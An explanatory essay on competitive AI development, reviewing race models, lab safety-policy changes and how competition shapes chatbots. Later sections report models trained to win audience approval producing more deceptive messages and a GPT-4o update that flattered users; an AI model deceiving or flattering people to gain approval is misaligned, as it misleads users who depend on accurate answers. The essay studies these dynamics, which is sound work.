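| Cost of a disaster to each firm | Both careful | Fast against careful | Careful against fast | Both fast | Greed | Fear | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 42.5 | 47 | 2 | 20 | 4.5 | 18 | Both fast |
| 200 | 37.5 | 30 | −15 | 0 | −7.5 | 15 | Both careful, or both fast |
| 800 | 7.5 | −72 | −117 | −120 | −79.5 | −3 | Both careful |

Greed, the incentive to go fast when a rival is careful, disappears if each firm would lose more than 137.5 in a disaster. Fear, the incentive to go fast when a rival is also going fast, remains until that loss reaches 700. The thresholds are so far apart because the first firm to go fast raises the chance of a disaster by 12 percentage points, while the second raises it by only 3. A firm whose rival is already going fast can therefore do little to prevent a disaster by being careful, and would give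 up most of its chance of winning. If each firm would lose 200 in a disaster, a firm should be careful only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to be careful too.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on LessWrong, finds a similar change in incentives when two sides choose whether to build superintelligence at all. If losing control of the AI would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, then once the chance of losing control exceeds 10%, each side would want to build it if the other did, but not alone.

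*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes, more bleakly, that the size of the disaster does not affect the decision, because the same loss appears in everyone's payoff and cancels out. But the loss cancels out only if a firm's own choice does not change the probability of disaster. In the example above, going fast always makes a disaster more likely, so the prospect of a bad enough disaster deters both firms.

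### More teams and more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among n teams to build AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses any safety level s from 0 to 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is high, capability affects who wins much more than lowering safety does.

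A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to the team, so its expected gain is εse/μ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and its AI would now be more dangerous if it did, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when s = μ/(en). Safety therefore falls as the number of teams rises, because each team is less likely to win and so expects to lose less from making its own AI more dangerous.

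The formulas in the paper give these chances of a disaster when μ is 2 and e is 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this model, information makes the race more dangerous because teams can tell when taking risks will help them win. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks. If all teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team always wins, but it is only as careful as its lead over the second team allows, so a close race is very dangerous.

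Adding teams can also lower the risk. If skill matters far more than cutting corners (μ = 10) and each team knows only its own capability, the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five, because only weak teams cut corners and the best of five teams is rarely weak. Halving the enmity between teams cuts the risk from 60% to 20% in the five-team race where no team knows any team's capability, including its own.

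### Racing for a prize that is not worth having

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed, which helps them reach AGI first, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely but slows them down. In the model, if the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts a larger share into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster.

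They also find that above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. In an article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explained that a disaster would hit a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

The two-firm race works the same way if each firm would lose 250 in a disaster. When both go fast, each can expect to lose 10. But a firm that drops out can expect to lose 50 if its rival keeps going fast, and 12.5 even if its rival slows down. So both stay in the race, although each could expect to gain 35 if both went carefully.

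In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but its effect on the risk of disaster reverses at the critical market size. When there are few firms, extra resources can reduce the risk because firms spend some of them on safety, so limiting their computing power could make disaster more likely. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

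*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who push a risky activity towards an unknown threshold that endangers them all if crossed. In the model, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, but adding more makes everyone less reckless. Whether a given level of activity can last depends only on the most reckless player.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) shows how much the effect of extra labs depends on where the danger comes from. If the industry's total danger at a given pace does not depend on the number of labs, adding labs makes each one race harder. If every lab adds its own danger, each may slow down as others join, although total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

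Gan also estimates the length and risk of a race between three labs, from the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human experts in every field. The racing labs take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The pace that would be best for the labs jointly would take 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. If the labs kept racing but each had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, instead of 5%, the chance would still be 54%.

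Gan took the 18-month and 75% figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that the labs would choose to race that hard. The calculation is evidence about how much a common speed limit might help if labs are in such a race, but not about whether they are in one.

One firm's restraint achieves much less in Gan's model, because the other firms slow down only partway. In the two-firm race, the effect of one firm promising to be careful depends on the size of the loss from a disaster. If the loss is 200, a rival that believes the promise does best by being careful too. If the loss is 100, the rival does best by going fast, and the firm that made the promise can expect a payoff of only 2.

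### Should states speed up, or slow each other down?

Two papers from RAND apply similar reasoning to the United States and China. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) consider when a state should accelerate its AI development even though doing so reduces safety. The first country to build AGI gets A and the other gets B. A careful country has a chance x, below one half, of beating one that accelerates. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the extra risk.

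A country that accelerates against a careful rival gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than the loss, and in a stag hunt if the loss is larger. In the stag hunt, mutual caution is as stable as mutual acceleration.

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, so the gain is 24. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma if c is 10 and a stag hunt if c is 40. However high c is, each country will accelerate if it expects the other to, because one country's acceleration already imposes the whole cost on both. Abraham and her co-authors acknowledge that strategies might change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one.

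In a repeated version of the model, countries choose again every round until AGI arrives. Suppose c is 10, racing and being careful earn the same before AGI arrives, and the countries have agreed to be careful, with each free to race forever once the other breaks the agreement. Keeping the agreement is worth 60. Breaking it is worth 74 if AGI arrives in that round and 50 if it does not, since both countries race from then on. Breaking it is therefore better only if the chance of AGI arriving in that round is above about 42%. Such an agreement becomes harder to keep as AGI looks closer.

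*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026) models two rival countries that can sabotage each other. Both economies grow fastest if the countries cooperate, but sabotage is the better choice for each country, so both sabotage. The prospect of AGI-enabled "wonder weapons" and of preemptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. Repeating the game also makes it worse, although repetition can help countries cooperate in the model by Abraham and her co-authors. In Root's model, a promise to slow AI development may not be enough, because a state that kept it could still attack its rival's AI.

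Root agrees with the other paper that danger can lead rivals to cooperate. He finds that the two countries may have reason to work together to keep AGI from spreading once he adds risks that accumulate, such as AI escaping control or spreading to other actors.

### What happens when rivals can watch each other

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their safety levels once, so they can use information about a rival only to judge how close the race is. Rivals that can keep adjusting their speed can also use information to reward restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time while safety research advances steadily. In this model, a disaster can happen only while the most advanced AI exceeds what safety research can handle.

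Suppose full-speed development raises a firm's own profits by 20% a year and lowers its rival's by 10%, and safety research moves half as fast. Suppose also that the annual risk of disaster is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety. The formulas in the paper then give three cases:

- Below 5% a year, the firms race, because the extra profit from racing together outweighs the danger.
- Between 5% and 10%, both racing and pacing are stable, so what each firm does depends on what it expects from the other.
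- Above 10%, pacing is stable but constant racing is not, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

Moderate danger can therefore be a bigger problem than extreme danger. At a risk of 4% a year, the firms race, and the chance of a disaster within ten years is about 33%.

In the middle case, the threat of a race can keep both firms at the safe pace. Secrecy weakens this threat, because a firm that develops AI internally can build a lead before its rival finds out. The firms then stay at the safe pace only if they learn about each other's progress quickly enough.

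More transparency does not always help. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models two firms that can stop only permanently, and each suspects the other might never stop. If they trust each other very little, they race until disaster. If they have moderate trust, both may stop immediately, but detecting a stop faster can at first undermine this outcome, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first. If detection becomes faster still, stopping immediately becomes stable again.

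### Numbers that nobody has measured

Most of these models point towards some form of coordination, but they recommend different measures, and each result depends on something nobody has measured.

| Model | What would make the race safer | What nobody has measured |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Less enmity, usually fewer teams and often less information | How much cutting corners speeds up development |
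| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Fewer firms, credible commitments, a cautious public project | The market size above which AGI is not worth winning |
| Gan | A speed limit for every lab, or immediate publication of all findings | How much danger each month of delay removes |
| Abraham and colleagues | A smaller advantage for the first country, and ways to verify restraint | How that advantage compares with the shared risk |
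| Root | Cooperation to keep AGI from spreading | How large the accumulated risks are |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Faster safety research, more patient firms, quicker detection | How risk grows as AI gets ahead of safety research |

Some of the recommendations conflict. Publishing every finding removes the contest in Gan's model because no lab can get ahead. But in the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, teams with similar capabilities take the most risk when they know how close the race is. Gan also notes that, in practice, findings would be published with delays and foreign rivals could use them.

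Beliefs about the risks may matter as much as the risks themselves. Abraham and her co-authors assume that both countries agree about them. Suppose instead that one firm in the two-firm race thinks it would lose 100 in a disaster and the other thinks it would lose 200. The first goes fast whatever its rival does. The second would be careful if its rival were, but it knows the first will go fast, so it does too. One firm's lower estimate is enough to start a race here, much as the most reckless player sets the limit in Polborn's model.

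### What people did in an experimental race

Experiments can test how people behave when they have to choose between speed and caution, though they cannot measure the danger of AGI. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online to play as companies in two-player races. Their main analysis covers 338 participants.

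In each round, each player chose safe or unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. Safe development moved a player forward one step and unsafe development one and a half. Unsafe development also earned more points, 2.4 rather than 1 against a safe opponent and 2 rather than 0.6 against an unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after each round from then on. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, or the players split them if they were tied.

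A winner could then suffer a setback that wiped out all their earnings. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had played unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

The researchers registered two main predictions before collecting data, and the results supported neither. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but the two groups played unsafe about equally often. They also expected a person's general attitude to risk, measured with a choice between gambles, to predict unsafe play, but it did not.

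The rules may help explain the first result. Two players who always choose safe development can each expect 59 points over nine rounds. If one of them makes a single unsafe move, that player can expect about 99 points, because they win the whole prize with only a 10% risk of a setback, even in the 90% group. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% therefore did little to make a single unsafe move less attractive.

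Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group after seeing that people were not behaving as their original model predicted. Their test statistics and regression estimates indicate that this group played unsafe more often than the others, by about a third of a standard deviation, although one figure caption gives the opposite direction. The difference suggests that private risk can influence behaviour when the contrast is large enough, but the comparison is weaker because the researchers collected this group's data at a different time.

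They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that people tended to respond to unsafe play with unsafe play. In one regression, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just made one. In another, which accounted for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the estimated effect was much smaller and just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). Part of the pattern may therefore come from differences between pairs.

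The evidence that falling behind led people to take risks is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Among people who had just played safe against a safe opponent, those further behind were more likely to switch to unsafe play, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among those who had just played unsafe against a safe opponent, the estimated effect of being further behind was small and in the opposite direction.

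These patterns are worth testing in a new experiment. If they hold up, one company's restraint could spread as recklessness does, and helping companies that fall behind might stop them from gambling. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest testing measures such as monitoring, binding commitments and coordinated slowdowns.

Their experiment also left out the shared danger that is central to the formal models. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, so players didn't have to weigh the harm their haste might do to others. The players were members of the public, whereas companies may increasingly consult AI about such choices. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tested frontier language models in the same race and found that they adopted more extreme policies than people did.

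## How have AI companies behaved as their models became more capable?

Unlike volunteers in an online race, who risk very little, AI companies risk their business, and they publish policies that show how they plan to treat their rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic have both rewritten their safety policies to make some precautions depend on what competitors do. If more capable AI weakened the incentive to compete, we would expect these companies to have become more willing to promise caution whatever their rivals did.

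### A promise to help the winner

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. It wrote in its 2018 charter that it was concerned late-stage AGI development might become a race that left no time for safety. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It gave as a typical trigger the other project having "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

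This promise could end a race if it worked. A company that expects to join the winner has less to fear from losing, and the leader has less need to cut corners to stay ahead. But the promise requires nothing of OpenAI until OpenAI itself decides that a rival is close enough and careful enough. In the same charter, OpenAI also committed to staying at the cutting edge of AI, because it thought campaigning for safety would not be enough.

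Altman left the clause out of the principles he published in April 2026, though it was still on OpenAI's website that June. He wrote only that OpenAI expects it will sometimes need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, which is a much smaller concession than helping a rival to win.

OpenAI also changed how much its investors could gain. In 2019 it set up a commercial arm that capped their returns. OpenAI explained in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that without a cap it might chase unlimited profit and "risk deploying something potentially catastrophically dangerous". In October 2025 it removed the cap and turned this arm into a public benefit corporation, a business whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit keeps formal control because it still appoints the directors, but it owned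 only about a quarter of the new company.

The obvious explanation for OpenAI's restructuring is that it needed money for computing power, and investors wanted ordinary shares in return. SoftBank, one of the largest investors, could cut its investment by billions of dollars if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025. This could have happened without OpenAI's leaders becoming greedier, because a company that refused such terms would have had less to spend than its rivals.

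OpenAI also dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement (Gioino, 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*). The 2024 version cut almost everything except the aim of making AGI benefit "all of humanity" (Willison, 2026, *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*). This change is weaker evidence than the loss of the cap, because OpenAI kept promising to develop AI safely in other documents, including the safety policy it published in April 2025.

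### Safeguards that depend on rivals

In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised not to release models with certain dangerous abilities until its safeguards had made the risk small enough. For the most dangerous abilities, such as fully automating AI research, it promised to halt development until it had worked out what safeguards it would need. But if another developer released an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require".

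OpenAI set conditions on loosening its safeguards in response to a rival. It would have to confirm what the rival had done, announce the change, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

A reasonable argument for the clause is that locking down one model prevents less harm if terrorists can already get help with a weapon from another. But by the same logic, a firm has little reason to stay careful once its rival has stopped, as in the two-firm race.

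The conditions allow a large drop in safeguards. If OpenAI's safeguards blocked 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's blocked 50%, OpenAI could lower its own to 60%, which is still more protective than the rival's, as long as it judged that the overall risk had barely changed.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause when it appeared. Adding it did not by itself weaken any safeguard, and OpenAI would have to announce any use of it. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

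Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021 because they were worried about safety, and the company began with a stricter promise. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, to pausing if its models were about to become more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Anthropic described the 2024 version as maintaining its commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

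Anthropic gave up that commitment in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists the precautions the company thinks the whole industry should take, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused and the others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". For its most capable models, it now promises to delay only in certain situations.

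| Situation | Promise before February 2026 | Promise since |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is well ahead | Pause until safeguards are adequate | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Every leading rival has strong safeguards | Pause until safeguards are adequate | Match or exceed the rivals' safeguards, delaying if necessary |
| The race is close and a leading rival is careless | Pause until safeguards are adequate | No promise to delay |

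Anthropic's policy is now roughly that of a cautious player in a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is the best choice only if the others cooperate too. The last row describes when such a player has reason to hurry.

Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons for the new policy that had less to do with rivals. It had become hard to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Newer models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but a long laboratory trial did not clearly show that they were dangerous. The American government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. One company probably could not build some of the safeguards alone, and a RAND report had concluded that protecting a model from the most capable governments was "currently not possible".

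These reasons do not fully explain the change, because a company with no rivals could have waited until it understood the risks better or had better security. Waiting is unattractive because others would carry on. Anthropic itself blames a "collective action problem", though it says the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses and careless ones overtake it, "has not yet arisen".

Anthropic kept the less expensive part of its earlier promise. In May 2025 it introduced the safeguards its policy required for models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons, at what it called "reasonable costs". That month it also narrowed the requirement so that its security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that large numbers of outside users posed the greater danger. Before the more expensive safeguards fell due,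 it dropped its promise to pause.

Many outside experts share Anthropic's concern about careless rivals. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds, seeing each other's reasoning and revising their answers. They gave "competitive dynamics", meaning a race that makes companies or states more likely to release unsafe AI, an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, tied for the highest of any risk. On average, they estimated a 16.6% chance that it would cause a catastrophe within five years if nobody took further precautions. With practical precautions, the estimate fell to between 5% and 10%.

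The study defined a catastrophe as over a million deaths or a loss of over $100 billion, so 16.6% is not the experts' estimate of the chance of mass death. The experts may also have counted the same imagined disaster under both racing and dangerous capabilities. But the lower figure suggests they think the danger from racing can be reduced even if the race continues.

### Checking whether companies keep their word

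*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments they had made to the American government in 2023. For each commitment, companies earned credit for specific actions that public evidence showed they had taken. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. On protecting models from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

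A company that scored zero on security had published no evidence of security measures, but it may still have had some, since describing them publicly could help thieves. The study also covers a single period, so it cannot show whether companies became less careful as their models improved.

Outsiders can learn more when a company shares internal data. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, used Anthropic's internal data to study how fast the company's models were improving. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, it estimated that they were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR also judged that Anthropic's August risk report had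 understated the acceleration.

Anthropic may have made these redactions for safety, since methods that speed up AI research could make every rival's models dangerous sooner. It may also have wanted to protect its lead. Either motive would lead to the same redactions, and Anthropic's policy permits redactions both for public safety and to protect intellectual property. Letting METR see the evidence was a concession, but a rival deciding whether it is safe to slow down would have to rely on METR's judgement, because it could not examine the evidence itself.

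### How much can investors press for speed?

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026. It raised a record $81 billion, and its market value was about $2 trillion on the first day, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). It raised another $26 billion privately from companies including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft.

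Like OpenAI's commercial arm, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it has to balance shareholders' interests against "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for its shares because of this. The status allows Anthropic's directors to put safety ahead of profit but does little to force them to, because the company is registered in Delaware, where only shareholders can sue if directors neglect the public purpose.

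Anthropic's public shareholders cannot vote its founders out for going too slowly. The blogger thezvi explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the seven founders own about 10% of the company but hold 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters through one special share, however many shares the company issues. A trust with no financial stake elects most of the directors, though the founders and employees together can overrule it. The arrangement worried a Los Angeles Times columnist, who pointed out in *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) that investors would have to trust the founders to do the right thing.

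Anthropic is also under pressure because it has committed to spend nearly $900 billion on computing power. Spread evenly over ten years, that would be about $90 billion a year. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, an annual rate of about $67 billion. Customers mostly pay for what they use, while many of Anthropic's costs are fixed, so NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* lists slower growth among the risks to the company's finances.

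Growth in turn depends on new models, so a long pause would be very expensive even if no shareholder complained. Anthropic wrote in a draft of its prospectus, the document that describes a company to investors, that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases was "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development". *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) quotes the draft and notes that the company released a new version of its Opus model ten days after Amodei published an essay calling for pacing.

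In the filing, Anthropic also warned investors that the big cloud companies that supply its computing power sell rival AI models and might favour their own. By thezvi's reading, Anthropic would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too, and expects to lose to its rivals if it cannot use AI to improve its own AI. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, said the company was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI".

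Anthropic could afford a short pause, though. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, before it raised roughly $105 billion more in a November share sale. Amodei argued that the money made the company freer to be careful. He promised to take "as long as is necessary" over safety and not to "bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*), and within two weeks he announced a short delay in training the next model. The sale gave Anthropic more money to survive a slowdown, but it also helps to fund spending commitments that make a long one harder.

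### Models that companies held back

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general sale because it was so good at hacking. Instead it gave the model to selected organisations so they could find and fix weaknesses in their software. Anthropic later extended this programme, Project Glasswing, to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

Anthropic seems to have had good grounds for caution, even if it also welcomed the publicity. A company could exaggerate its product's danger to advertise it, but Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found a real jump in the ability of Anthropic's model to exploit weaknesses, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding weaknesses in practice.

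By holding Mythos back, Anthropic gave up sales to everyone outside the programme, but only for two months. In June it put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. If Anthropic was as far ahead of its rivals as it was ahead of the trend, it could wait that long with little risk of losing its lead. In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, the leading team is likewise only as careful as its lead allows. The episode shows that a leader may accept some loss for the sake of safety, but it doesn't show what Anthropic would have done if OpenAI had been about to release an equally capable model.

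OpenAI may have given up more. In September 2026 it held back a new model after poor results in safety tests, when it was already behind Anthropic in revenue. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reports that Altman had also signalled that OpenAI would not go ahead with its own share listing as safety risks mounted.

Self-interest could also explain OpenAI's behavior. A model that misbehaved in public might have lost OpenAI customers or brought lawsuits, and companies often postpone listings when investors are nervous. Anthropic's successful listing then increased the pressure on OpenAI to move quickly (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*).

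### Does safety pay?

If customers and recruits prefer careful companies, competition among firms could make AI safer. Anthropic's leaders call this a race to the top. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), Amodei has argued that businesses want models they can understand and control, and that avoiding disaster also requires such models.

Some evidence suggests that researchers favor companies that prioritize safety. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligent AI, joined Anthropic in 2024 after publicly complaining that OpenAI was putting products ahead of safety. Anthropic can also lose researchers over safety concerns. On the day its shares began trading, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September 2026, joined a protest outside its headquarters calling for a ban on AI that improves itself.

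Companies also copy each other's precautions. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted policies broadly like Anthropic's within months of its first one, and some companies later introduced similar filters against requests for help with biological weapons. They may have been responding to the same evidence of danger, or expecting laws requiring such measures. But in its 2025 framework, OpenAI acknowledged that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards paralleled Anthropic's. In the same document, it reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival's were weak.

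Cheap precautions probably spread most easily. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic promised to make "a significant effort" to match a competitor's better safeguard if this would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor. It did not promise to delay a model to do so.

Customers have most reason to pay for safety that protects them. A bank may pay extra for an AI agent that will not leak its clients' data. The bank gains much less from a filter that stops a stranger from making a weapon, and it loses a little whenever the filter blocks a harmless question. A race to the top on safety could therefore make AI more reliable for its buyers but do too little to prevent disasters that would mostly hurt others.

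Anthropic told investors that it believed the market would reward trustworthy AI, but that the returns on its safety spending were unclear. Wang and Soni report that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety work. That figure may understate the effort, since some safety work relies more on people than on computing power, but it is close to the 5% that Gan assumed for labs in an all-out race.

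## How does competition shape what AI products are like?

Customers can reward honesty and safety only when they notice them. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug's side effects can see at once whether the answer is clear and confident, but may never find out whether it is true. A chatbot that sounds better can therefore win customers from a more accurate competitor.

Developers train their models partly on such preferences. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it gives a model a prompt, rates the responses with several "reward signals", and adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct or safe, and others measure whether users like it. All are imperfect measures of what serves people, so training can raise a model's ratings without making it more useful. Competition makes a flawed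 measure hard to abandon, because a developer that ignores rankings and what users like may lose customers to one that doesn't.

### Training a model to win

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested the effects of training a model purely to beat rivals. Two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who compared pairs of messages and picked the ones they preferred. El and Zou trained each model on the winning messages. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience would think of each message. The models had instructions to stay truthful.

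The table shows the results for text feedback. A model that had learned nothing useful would win 50% of its contests against its untrained version. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each message was deceptive.

| Task | Model | Contests won after training | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
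| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. Another wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people when the news story said at least 78. Both models also wrote more populist campaign statements and more posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour.

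The study's abstract makes these effects sound larger than they are. It reports a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, which is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8%. For sales and elections, it pairs gains from one model or training method with rises in deception from another. Qwen's increase in deception for sales was about four more misleading pitches in 1,024. Llama's social media posts became more accurate while winning more readers.

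The results also depended on how El and Zou described the simulated audience. When they used age, income and other demographic facts instead of personality, training again made the models more persuasive and increased misleading pitches and populism. But election disinformation did not rise on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

Real people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), almost exactly as the simulation predicted. This is good evidence that a simulated audience can predict which pitch appeals to people. It is weaker evidence of what would happen in a real shop, because nobody in the test received the product. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can look things up and penalise invented claims. A shop that promises silicone and sends plastic will have to give refunds and will get bad reviews, but a voter may never learn that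 a campaign statement was false.

Developers can refuse to sell this kind of training. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini on election material, OpenAI's service rejected the job. They found no comparable restriction on training models for sales or social media.

### Flattery and advertising

OpenAI made a similar mistake in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

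The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Before the launch, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it. It later called this "the wrong call" and promised to block launches over such problems even when users' ratings were good.

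OpenAI did not mention rivals in its explanation, and a monopolist might also have relied on thumbs-up ratings. The episode is therefore better evidence that popularity is a poor measure of an answer's quality than that competition caused the error. But a company competing for users has a stronger reason to give them what they like now. Bad publicity also hurts such a company more, which may help explain why OpenAI acted within days.

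Advertising could strengthen the incentive to hold people's attention. In February 2026 OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on ChatGPT's free and cheapest paid plans. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI begins testing ads inside ChatGPT* reports that Altman had previously warned that ads could erode trust. It links the decision to OpenAI's infrastructure commitments of over $1.4 trillion, against annual revenue of about $20 billion.

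OpenAI promised in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that ads would not influence answers and that advertisers would not see conversations. It also said it would not optimise for the time people spend on ChatGPT. It has since opened ChatGPT ads to more advertisers. In *Expanding access to AI with ChatGPT ads*, OpenAI says it chooses ads to fit a user's current conversation and may also draw on their wider use of ChatGPT, depending on their country and settings.

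These promises rule out the most obvious abuse, selling the answer itself. But OpenAI still has an incentive to encourage longer and more revealing conversations, which give it more chances to show ads and more information for choosing them. That doesn't prove OpenAI has acted on the incentive, and outsiders would find it hard to check because many changes that keep people talking also make a chatbot more useful.

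### Climbing the rankings

Few buyers can test dozens of models themselves, so public rankings matter to developers. By September 2026, Google's best model had slipped to tenth place on an index run by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. Meta's chief AI officer posted "gemini who?" just after Meta's new model overtook it (Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026)).

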